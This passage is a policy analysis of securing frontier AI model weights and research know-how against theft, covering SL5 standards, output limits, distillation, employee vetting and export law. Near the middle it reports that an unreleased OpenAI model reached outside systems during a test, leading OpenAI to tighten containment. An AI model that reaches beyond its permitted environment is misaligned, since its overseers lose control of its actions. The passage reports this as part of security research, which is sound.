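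RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. A restricted software interface can ease the conflict by letting researchers run and study a model without letting them download its weights.

Ordinary encryption protects model weights while they are stored or sent between machines. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who controls the machine at that moment may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the chip that the rest of the machine cannot read. Before the chip receives the key, it must prove cryptographically that it is genuine and running approved software.

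RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next step, but in 2024 it was not ready for commercial use. It remains a priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, but that interest is more relevant to the paper's calls for audits than to its calls for better chips.

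Two-person approval means no single employee can export the weights or retrieve the keys that protect them. This should stop an employee acting alone or a hacker who has taken over one employee's account. It does little against an intruder who exploits a software flaw to bypass approval. The second person must also understand the request, or the arrangement will be as weak as Microsoft's use of digital escorts was.

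An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet, so a distant hacker cannot log in over the internet. Determined attackers have crossed such gaps before. RAND includes Iran's nuclear programme among the heavily protected targets that suffered severe breaches. Isolation also conflicts with how developers earn money, because the copies of a model that customers use must be connected to those customers. A company can still isolate the copies it uses for training and research.

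### Limiting outgoing data

The last of the main defences relies on the size of the file. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, and the time needed to send it is:

time in seconds = 8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ speed in bits per second

The transfer takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. The slower speed would give the security team much more time to notice the theft.

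The calculation assumes that the thief needs the whole file, cannot shrink it, and uses the full capacity of a single connection without interruption. The times double at two bytes per parameter and halve if the thief compresses the weights to half a byte each, which loses some quality. A thief who hides the theft in normal traffic has to go more slowly, and at 1 percent of the gigabit connection the transfer would take about nine days. The limit must also be in the hardware, because an intruder who controls the software could raise any limit set there, and even a hardware limit on network traffic will not stop someone from carrying out a disk.

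A limit on outgoing data also restricts the model's legitimate work, but a research team would hardly notice because text takes up very little space. At roughly six bytes per English word, a 1-megabit-per-second connection carries about 20,000 words a second, enough for 400 people to receive answers at 50 words a second each.

The operator of a popular commercial service would notice immediately. If 100,000 customers received answers at the same speed, the service would need about 240 megabits a second. A thief who took over that entire capacity could send out the weights in a little over nine hours. Images and video would require far more capacity.

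This helps to explain a heated disagreement among RAND's experts about output limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that need not interfere with legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. The supporters have a strong case for a model that only the developer's staff use, and the critics have a strong case for a mass-market chatbot.

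### The SL5 Standard

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI developers, is trying to make it achievable. It published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

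The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion, and techniques years ahead of the public state of the art. It mainly considers a developer whose models are close to automating AI research. At that point, the draft argues, a model may be worth more for the research it does inside the company than for its subscription revenue.

The proposed defence has two parts, one inside the other. The outer part is an air-gapped network for training, research and internal use. It can connect several sites, but only through links encrypted by at least two devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

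The most sensitive models, and the few programs that need direct access to them, are kept in "weight enclaves" inside that network. Each enclave must be in a single building. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on an encrypted physical drive. Only software that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature can run there.

The buildings resemble the secure rooms where governments handle their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and shielding blocks the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. Staff enter through two interlocking doors and cannot bring in wireless devices. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

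Developers need to plan years ahead to meet these requirements. A company can install new software in a week, but it cannot easily add a shielded shell to a data centre full of working machines. Chips take even longer, because manufacturers have to include security features before they finalise the design. A developer that waits until a chip is on sale must accept whatever protection it has.

Current chips do not protect model weights well enough. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor, and that commercial security designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks. A developer that wants suitable chips in 2029 therefore has to negotiate with manufacturers now.

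Even that date may be too late. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If it is right, the models that most need SL5 protection will exist at least a year before the buildings do. Until then, developers would have to protect them with weaker measures, such as tighter access and output limits, or delay training them.

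### What SL5 would mean for researchers

AI researchers often work by trying a few lines of code, looking at the result and trying again. The draft bans this kind of interactive programming inside the weight enclaves, where all code must be tested and signed before it runs. Researchers could still experiment quickly in the outer network, and AI models could write and run their own experiments there on restricted machines. But studying the inner workings of a top model requires direct access to its weights, so safety researchers could be among those most affected.

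The ban on cameras, microphones and video calls would make it harder to work with colleagues elsewhere. Visitors and staff without the highest internal clearance would need an escort. The draft does allow secure offices in cities such as San Francisco, so researchers would not have to move to a remote data centre.

Training could suffer most. Developers that train one model at several sites have to move very large amounts of data between them, and the draft would force them to send most of it on physical drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that some kinds of training could be synchronised once a day this way, but they admit that the rule may make distributed training impossible. They have asked for evidence on whether strong encryption could make a direct link safe enough.

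The proposed network has no publicly accessible systems, so a developer could not run a commercial service inside it. To sell access to a protected model, the developer would have to keep another copy outside the network with weaker protection, and a spy agency would presumably target that copy. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed whether models could answer users at all under SL5 as an open question. As drafted, the standard makes most sense for models that developers keep for their own use.

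Another problem is that a developer still needs new training data from outside, which an attacker could have poisoned. The draft requires staff to hold external data in a separate area and screen it, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. A developer could therefore meet every requirement and still be vulnerable to poisoned data.

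### Where government would have to help

AI developers most clearly need government help with checking staff, because private companies cannot search intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call their proposed system of background checks the strongest practical substitute for government clearances, but they are unsure it would be enough. Developers may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new legal authority.

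The government could also provide better equipment. Agencies and their contractors can use encryption devices that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard than the draft requires. A government programme for trusted chip manufacturing could supply some components, but only to companies with government contracts.

*After Mythos*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Covino, proposes that agencies and companies run a small secure system for answering users' requests, to find out what the strongest protections cost and whether they work. This seems a sensible first step before anyone builds a whole SL5 site, because many disagreements about SL4 and SL5 concern lost productivity, which a trial could measure.

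### Where developers stand now

Outsiders know little about the security of individual companies, partly because a full account of a developer's defences would help attackers. Anthropic removes some details from its published plans for this reason.

Anthropic has made quick but incomplete progress. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security and was running work on them to measure the loss of productivity. It had not put as much effort into physical security, so the prototype is more a trial than a protected site. Anthropic plans to run some models on isolated systems soon, and aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

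Anthropic expects its current measures to protect models against most attackers, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". That caveat is reasonable for any security team, but the statement is much less than a promise to stop China's best hackers.

Google has set out the security levels it considers appropriate without stating which level it has reached. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could greatly help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. This level is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The framework recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for those that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

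Google's reasoning on cyberattacks looks weak after the events of 2026. It accepts that states may want such models but argues that automated defence and social adaptation make higher security unnecessary. But defenders need time to find and fix their weaknesses, and a state that stole a model like Anthropic's Mythos on the day it was ready could use it before they finished. Google adds that its actual security may often exceed these recommendations.

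Google and Anthropic both argue that they cannot protect model weights alone. Google says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field adopts them. Anthropic once committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry, which includes protection against insiders as senior as a chief executive.

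This argument has some merit, because if one developer spends heavily on security and a rival with an equally capable model does not, a spy agency will steal the rival's model. But the same argument can give every company a reason to wait for the others. Google can treat a model's security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, even if everyone's security is poor.

In August, OpenAI began tightening network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI made these changes to contain its own models, but tighter limits on network access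 also give a thief fewer ways to send out the weights.

Outside estimates of the companies' security are rough. In May 2025, Thiergart said most leading developers seemed to be finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. This was one expert's impression and is now 18 months old. A year after that estimate, Rosen and Covino still thought most leading developers were vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals, though their memo does not assess companies individually.

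Published safety policies are not much help in checking these claims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' policies against 65 criteria for managing risk. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The scores cover much more than security, and a company may do more or less than its policy says. But the researchers also found many promises too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

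The best-defended developers can probably now stop most criminals and many dishonest employees, but they probably could not reliably stop a major state that made them a priority. No state is confirmed to have stolen a leading model's weights, but that does little to change this estimate.

### Knowledge that leaves in conversation

A rival can gain a great deal without stealing the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques and design know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of such improvements. A company that stole the latest methods could therefore train a comparable model with far fewer chips. This matters especially to Chinese developers,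 because American export controls limit their supply of chips.

These insights are much harder to contain than weights. They exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some take only a few lines to write down. Even a limit of 1 megabit per second would let a 100-kilobyte document through in under a second. An employee can also accidentally reveal a method over dinner or in a conference talk.

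Perfect weight security would not have prevented Ding's theft from Google or the alleged recording at OpenAI, since neither case involved stolen weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways in which insights can leak. The experts they consulted rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible for every kind of attacker to exploit, including amateurs. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know the whole of an important method. A researcher working on one part of the training process would see only the data and code for that part.

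Compartmentalisation seriously hinders research, because technical staff often make progress by hearing about problems outside their own team. The researchers think that developers can achieve the first three levels of protection for insights while remaining recognisable as companies. The top two levels could mean isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on technical staff's travel and communication. Thiergart has argued that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

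A developer can protect insights and weights differently. If it expects rivals to rediscover a technique within a few months, it should probably let its researchers discuss it freely. Strict secrecy makes more sense for the few methods that would save a rival years of work, although the developer may not know which those are until much later.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation also gets around weight security, because the copying firm needs only a large number of the model's answers. The weights never leave the developer's servers, and the copying firm may look like a legitimate heavy user to the developer's systems.

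Limits on outgoing data hardly help. A million answers of 1,000 words each would fill about 6 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of the size of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example. Even a 1-megabit-per-second connection could carry them in about 13 hours, and a commercial service has to allow far more traffic.

RAND included distillation among the 38 attack vectors it listed in 2024. Its SL3 defences include limiting how many requests one account can make and blocking queries that look malicious. A firm copying a model can respond by spreading its queries over many accounts. Tighter limits would also restrict honest customers, such as those who want a model to summarise a million documents. RAND found that experts were very uncertain how well many AI-specific defences would work.

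In September 2026 an American government advisory named six Chinese companies over distillation. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

How much distillation has contributed to China's AI progress is disputed. The House committees' November report attributed much of that progress to abilities extracted from American models. But the committees' chairmen want stricter controls, which gives them a reason to emphasize distillation, while Chinese companies have a reason to credit their own engineers.

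Distillation probably does not explain all of the progress, because it cannot supply the chips, the engineers or a capable model to start from, but it could account for a large part. To measure its share, researchers would need to compare similar models trained with and without answers from American models, and only the Chinese companies have the data to do that properly.

How much good weight security can do depends partly on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. If most of it does, rivals can stay close to the American lead even if no weights are stolen, and developers should put more effort into spotting suspicious customers. If little of it does, Chinese companies can build strong models on their own, and stopping distillation would not hold them back much.

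### Is a lead of a few months worth protecting?

Critics of expensive security can argue that secrecy preserves only a short lead. Rosen and Covino estimated in 2026 that China was roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. On that estimate, a Chinese company that stole the best American model would gain about that much time. A developer that slowed its own research by several months to prevent the theft might lose as much of its lead as it protected.

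This is a good objection to protecting an ageing model, but a weaker one to protecting the newest models. A state that keeps its access to a developer's systems can steal each new model as it appears, so it would never be months behind or have to pay for training. A delay of months also matters more when progress is fast. Rosen and Covino put the doubling time of model performance at about four months, so a gap of seven to eight months would equal almost two doublings.

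Defenders can use the time before attackers have a similar model to repair their systems. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos for this purpose. If someone had stolen the model in the first week, defenders would have lost much of that advantage.

Criminal groups and smaller states, as well as China, could steal model weights. They may be unable to train a leading model within eight months, or at all, but they could run a stolen one on rented chips.

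Thiergart replied that even if China had caught up completely, its spies might still want to corrupt an American developer's data or damage its models, especially once AI systems do most of the research. The developer might never make up a few weeks lost at that point. The risk of sabotage is a reason for secure buildings and trustworthy chips, even if both countries publish their weights. It is a weaker reason for strict secrecy, since a saboteur has to change a model rather than copy it.

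The objection is strongest once anyone can download a model of similar ability. Google accepts that higher security then brings limited benefit. A developer could reasonably move its older model to cheaper protection and use the space in its most secure facility for the next model.

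## Vetting employees who have sensitive access

Even if a developer encrypts its model weights and isolates its networks, some people still need access to them. Employers vet these people to decide whom to trust, checking their backgrounds, contacts and finances before they get sensitive access and often while they have it.

Vetting people by their conduct and contacts can lead to different decisions than excluding them by nationality. An employer using the first approach could reject an American who hides a foreign employer and accept a Chinese researcher who has declared her family ties and has no unexplained income. Under a rule based on passports, the employer would do the opposite. In practice the two approaches overlap, because questions about foreign contacts affect people who grew up abroad more.

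### How a US security clearance works

The government vets people through security clearances, which are required for access to classified information. A government agency has to sponsor each applicant, and the applicant must need classified information for official duties, according to RAND. With rare exceptions, applicants must also be US citizens. Most work on commercial AI models is not classified, so a developer cannot get clearances for its researchers just because their work is sensitive.

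An applicant first completes a long questionnaire, the SF-86, about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against records and may interview employers, neighbours, friends and family. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a former intelligence official recalls that this took about six months and that applicants to the CIA also take a polygraph test.

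An adjudicator then decides whether to trust the applicant, using 13 guidelines in a 2017 directive, SEAD-4. Three matter most for foreign espionage. The guideline on foreign influence covers relatives, friends and property abroad that another government could use as leverage. The guideline on foreign preference covers acts that favour another country over the United States, such as taking a post in a foreign government. The financial guideline covers heavy debts, which make a bribe tempting, and unexplained wealth, which might come from bribes.

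A single fact about an applicant rarely decides the case. A brother in Beijing is more concerning if he works for the Chinese state, and medical debts the applicant is repaying are less concerning than gambling debts the applicant hid. The drawback of this flexibility is that two careful adjudicators can disagree about the same person.

Agencies used to reinvestigate people with clearances every few years. They have phased this out in favour of continuous vetting, according to *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR (Legacy Metrics)*, an official progress report. Computers now search criminal, financial and other records for signs of trouble. In *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz (2026) told Congress on behalf of GAO that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 by mid-2025. An unresolved alert can hold up someone who has done nothing wrong. Jamison (2026),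 in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports a contractor's complaint that such alerts had delayed employees' moves to new programmes.

Clearances are also slow. According to the latest figures from ClearanceJobs, a contractor's employee waits 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance and 197 days for Secret. The Top Secret wait consists of 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide.

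Investigations have been getting faster. By the end of March 2026, DCSA was completing the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret investigations in an average of 57 days, according to *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*. DCSA has said that AI is cutting background checks from "months to hours", with humans reviewing the software's small decisions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But applicants can still wait four months for a decision after the investigation ends.

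It is hard to tell whether the whole process has improved. Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days government-wide in early 2025, against a goal of 114, but that average covers only the fastest 90 percent of cases, and DCSA has since changed how it counts. GAO also found that much of the data reported between 2020 and 2024 understated the waits.

When checks take a long time, employers are tempted to grant access before finishing them. Homeland Security Newswire cites a report that an aide worked at the White House for more than a year without completing the normal vetting process. An AI developer competing for researchers would face the same temptation.

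### Matching the check to the access

In their Just Security proposal, lawyers Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel propose that AI developers adopt part of this system. The government already investigates people more thoroughly when their jobs would let them do more damage. Khawam and Schnabel would have developers apply that principle in their technology control plans, the written rules on who may access controlled technology.

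| What the employee can reach | What the developer checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary company systems | Immigration status, and whether the person's name is on a government list of restricted parties |
| Unreleased models, including tests of whether they can help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | The same, plus travel, contacts, and business and financial ties abroad |
| Raw model weights, or the means to disable a model's safeguards | All of this in more depth, with a detailed questionnaire, factors taken from SEAD-4 and continuous vetting |

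The review of foreign ties comes from an arms-export rule that lets employers screen people for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Under the rule, nationality alone does not bar a person from controlled technical data.

Applied literally, this test could make nationality a factor again, because a researcher who phones her parents in Shanghai every Sunday has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. It could also miss a spy who meets a handler twice a year in Singapore, since those meetings may not be on record. The review is fairer and more useful if reviewers ask what a contact involves, such as money, requests for information or an attempt to conceal the relationship.

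Khawam and Schnabel also want developers to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Older access logs record who opened which file, but an employee with a powerful unreleased model may be able to generate sensitive information that is in no file. The new logs would give the developer evidence of employees' conduct after hiring, which no questionnaire can provide.

### The SL5 draft and current practice

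The draft SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, would go further. It would assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels and require everyone, even at the lowest, to complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's. The developer would check the answers against sources that private companies can lawfully use. At the top two levels, the developer would also interview the employee and the employee's referees.

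Employees with more access have more obligations. From the third level up, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they face restrictions after they leave the company. The developer would repeat its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Monitoring would range from periodic criminal-record checks to close observation of what people do on the most sensitive systems.

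A limit on second jobs would have covered Linwei Ding's start-up in China, though Google would still have had to find out about it. The restrictions on former employees may be hard to enforce. California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, though developers there can still hold former staff to confidentiality agreements.

Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and recruits by June 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. A year later, OpenAI was restricting who could learn about sensitive projects and had installed fingerprint scanners, according to Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. Abdulrahman Alfozan joined the company that July. The tighter screening did not keep him out, but there may have been nothing to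 find at that point.

Public information about developers' precautions in 2026 mostly concerns training and access. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a scenario from OpenAI's training in which a friendly parent at a playground turns out to be a spy. The company tells staff to wipe whiteboards, use privacy screens on public transport and leave clothes with its logo at home. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. These measures are inexpensive and probably help honest employees recognise an approach, but they will not stop an employee who wants to help a spy.

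OpenAI has also been correcting a more basic weakness. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story on NDTV, reports that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their work. In August a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories and that the main one does not contain model weights.

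Access limits like these determine how many people a developer needs to vet. If most engineers can read most projects, nearly all of them need the same grade of vetting. A developer should therefore reduce access first, which also limits the damage if someone breaks into a trustworthy employee's account. Background checks on employees would not have stopped researchers at the security company Hacktron AI, who in July broke into several OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the main code repository.

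### Spies who had already passed their checks

The best public evidence about the people vetting misses comes from PERSEREC, a Pentagon research centre that has kept a database of American spies for decades. Its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) examined 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences.

| When they began spying | Held a clearance at the time | Held none | Unknown |
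|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 12 | 5 |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 21 | 3 |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 29 | 1 |

Even in the most recent group, more than half of the spies in the database had passed the government's checks. The checks may still be useful, since several million people held clearances in those years and very few are known to have spied. The database cannot include people whom investigators turned away, people deterred by the prospect of a check, or spies who were never caught. It also excludes foreign nationals, so it provides no direct evidence about a large part of an AI developer's staff.

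Some employees began leaking secrets long after the government first cleared them. Benjamin Bishop was a retired army officer working as a contractor in Hawaii, with a Top Secret clearance. In 2011, aged 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference. They became lovers, and he gave her classified information, including details of nuclear war plans. He had to report foreign contacts, but he disguised her identity by putting a masculine version of her name on the form.

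Bishop's age was not unusual, since more than half of the recent spies were 40 or older when they began. Sixty percent volunteered rather than being recruited. Money was a motive for only 28 percent, and 68 percent received no payment, so a search for debts or sudden wealth would often have found nothing.

Other spies were working for a foreign service before they had access to secrets. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student, and she recruited her fellow student Ana Montes. Both trained in Cuba, where they practised for polygraph tests, and then took government jobs. Montes became the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for 17 years.

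At least six of the recent spies without clearances had lost their access and used secrets they remembered or had kept. AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale, because researchers often move between companies and take what they know with them.

The research gives little support to screening by birthplace. The Federation of American Scientists noted that an earlier edition of the PERSEREC study found 65 percent of American spies were native-born. That is well below the native-born share of all citizens, so naturalised citizens were over-represented, but screening only them would have missed about two-thirds of the spies.

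A one-time check cannot detect a decision someone has not yet made. Google hired Ding three years before he began copying its files. Aviv Nahum makes the same argument in Mint. He has a financial interest in it because he runs a start-up that sells tools for detecting insider threats, but the PERSEREC cases support him.

Repeating the check helps only if it can detect the relevant warning signs. Automated record searches would probably have missed Bishop's affair, which left no criminal record or unpaid bill. An employer might have had more success by noticing that he was taking classified documents home.

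### Why wide checks produce so many false alarms

An invented example shows why it matters how many people a developer vets. Suppose it vets 5,000 employees, of whom 5 are spies. Its check flags 60 percent of spies and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. The check therefore flags 3 spies (5 × 0.60) and about 100 innocent people (4,995 × 0.02). Only about 3 percent of the people flagged are spies.

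If the developer checks only the 200 people with the most sensitive access, and 2 of them are spies, the same check flags about 1 spy and 4 innocent people. About a fifth of those flagged are therefore spies.

| | All 5,000 staff, with 5 spies | 200 sensitive staff, with 2 spies | 200 sensitive staff, if spies are no more common there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged | 3 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Innocent people flagged | 100 | 4 | 4 |
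| Share of flagged people who are spies | 3% | 23% | 3% |

The middle column assumes that spies gather where the secrets are, making them ten times as common among the 200 as in the whole company. The last column shows what happens if they are spread evenly instead. Narrow vetting would still spare about 96 innocent people, but each flag would be no more reliable than if the whole company were vetted.

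Spies are probably more common in sensitive jobs, because foreign services seek out people with access. Nobody knows how much more common they are, or how many work at AI developers. Randy Watt, whose firm carries out security assessments, told *The Wall Street Journal* that catching one person means there are "half a dozen out there". Both his figure and the example's figure of five are guesses.

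The example also assumes that the check works equally well in both groups. Investigators with 200 files can spend more time on each, so they might do better than 60 percent. But they might do much worse against someone like Montes, whom a foreign service had trained to pass. The rates are illustrative, because there seems to be no good public estimate for private-sector vetting.

Repeated checks add false alarms. If the developer checked all 5,000 people every year and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 480 of them at least once in five years. Fewer people would be wrongly flagged if the errors kept falling on the same ones, but those people would have to clear their names repeatedly.

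If only 2 of a company's 5 spies are in the sensitive group, vetting that group alone leaves the other 3 unexamined. Those 3 may not be able to copy model weights, but they can still pick up valuable methods. This is a good reason to vet the people who work with unreleased models and important research methods, as well as the few who can move weights, but not to investigate the finances of everyone in marketing.

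A developer should look more closely at each flagged employee before dismissing anyone. At 3 percent, dismissing everyone flagged would remove 3 spies and ruin the careers of 100 innocent people. If the follow-up recognised 80 percent of the spies and cleared 95 percent of the innocent, about 2 spies and 5 innocent people would remain under suspicion.

### What the law allows

Most leading AI developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) governs many background checks. It applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on matters such as a candidate's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the candidate's written consent and let them request a copy of the report.

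Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities resist economic espionage. In *Stealth Stealing*, Lyons (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that ICRAA in effect prevents counterintelligence checks, because an employer should not share the results with the candidate. He wants Congress to override the law and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign influence. He also wants counterintelligence assessments and foreign-influence checks to be mandatory for every federal contractor and grant recipient.

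Lyons has a point about secrecy, because a spy who reads the report learns what the employer knows and possibly how it found out. But ICRAA does not ban these checks, and its rules on notice and consent do not apply to investigations of suspected wrongdoing. The conflict is mainly over routine screening, where most of the people flagged are likely to be innocent. If a researcher has confused someone with a namesake in Shenzhen, that person needs to see the report to correct it.

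To give Lyons all the secrecy he wants, Congress would have to amend the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act as well as override ICRAA, the California law. The federal act also requires consent when an employer buys a background report, and the employer must show the candidate that report before rejecting them because of it.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest two narrower solutions. First, the government could do the sensitive part of the check through the vetting help that the June memorandum NSPM-11 offers to willing companies. Officials would keep the intelligence and send the developer only a recommendation about access. Second, Congress could override the procedural parts of ICRAA and similar state laws, but only for defined sensitive AI jobs.

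Government checks would be more informative, but neither the developer nor the employee could easily challenge a mistaken recommendation. A contractor's employee who is refused a clearance normally receives written reasons and can ask for a hearing. Staff at AI developers should have similar rights, even if officials have to withhold some of the evidence.

The narrow override is a reasonable addition for jobs with direct access to weights. Lyons's version would remove protections from far more people, most of whom could do little damage.

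Discrimination law also limits how developers can vet staff. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to treat people worse because of their national origin, and immigration law protects citizens, permanent residents and refugees from many kinds of discrimination based on citizenship status. A developer can lower its legal risk by asking everyone in the same job the same questions. But a question about relatives in China will still affect Chinese-born staff most, and a developer that rejects many of them because of their answers may have to prove that the question is necessary for the job.

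Title VII makes an exception for jobs that must meet security requirements under a statute or executive order. A developer that vets staff voluntarily cannot rely on that exception. Cautious companies therefore have a legal reason to prefer a clear government requirement to a voluntary scheme.

### Objections from staff

Deep vetting is intrusive because employees must disclose their debts, relationships and drug use, even for a job that may involve no government secrets. In the Congressional Record (2026), Senator Ron Wyden complains that too many Americans have suffered serious breaches of privacy despite federal limits on who may obtain their background reports. Supporters can reply that nobody has to take a job with access to model weights, and that a separate unit can hold the file and tell managers only whether the person passed.

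The files would still be at risk if the government held them. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed breaches that had exposed vetting files on more than 22 million people. A spy agency that stole a database of AI researchers' debts and foreign relatives could use it to find people to recruit. Whoever holds the data should collect less of it and delete a person's records when they no longer have sensitive access.

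Monitoring can also discourage legitimate complaints. According to official guidance included in the SL5 draft, some insiders show signs of disgruntlement or conflict with colleagues before they commit a crime, but using personnel records to look for those signs raises significant privacy concerns. OpenAI employees spent years warning managers that the company's security was too weak, according to NDTV. A crude system could have scored those employees as disgruntled when they were trying to prevent espionage. Monitoring what people do with sensitive files would be safer than monitoring whether they argue with their managers.

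Staff of Asian descent have particular reason to worry. In *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying*, Saxena quotes a security analyst who said that "simply maintaining ties to certain countries" could leave a person open to exploitation. That may be true, but millions of people have such ties, and having them is very weak evidence of spying. Some companies use commercial software to flag individuals for further screening, which could repeat this crude judgement on a large scale.

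Lyons wants much tougher rules but does not accept that reasoning. He told senators that any law should target the Chinese party-state and not Chinese people, who are often its first victims. He also said he did not recommend outright bans on Chinese students, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group. His proposals include protecting researchers who report that Beijing is pressuring them.

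Without waiting for Congress, AI developers could promise that honestly reporting an approach by a foreign agent will not by itself lead to dismissal, and that anyone who has to leave a sensitive project during an inquiry will keep their pay. A researcher who expects to lose her job for reporting an approach will probably keep quiet, and the company then loses its best chance of learning about it.

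Senator Jim Banks has promoted a provision in the annual defence bill that would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats, as he explained to Fox. If "potential" covered every flagged employee, the companies would mostly be reporting innocent people. They should report a case only after a closer look finds evidence of wrongdoing or a serious attempt at recruitment.

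## Restricting access by nationality

A developer could avoid many of the difficulties of vetting by denying all foreign citizens access to its sensitive work, however trustworthy they are individually. American export law already pushes companies towards this in some cases. In June 2026 the government applied that law to two of the most capable AI models, and the company that built them had to deny access to its own foreign staff.

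### How export law treats foreign staff

Under US law, an engineer in California who explains a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague on a work visa has exported it to China. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule covers source code and "technology", roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A conversation or seeing equipment that reveals the technology is enough to count as an export, according to *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

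An employer needs a licence to share information with a foreign employee only if it would need one to send the same information to that employee's country. It may therefore need a licence to show a design to a Chinese engineer but not to a German one. The rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or refugees with protected status, nor does it cover published research, which is already available abroad. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* justify the rule by saying that working side by side is the most effective way to transfer design know-how.

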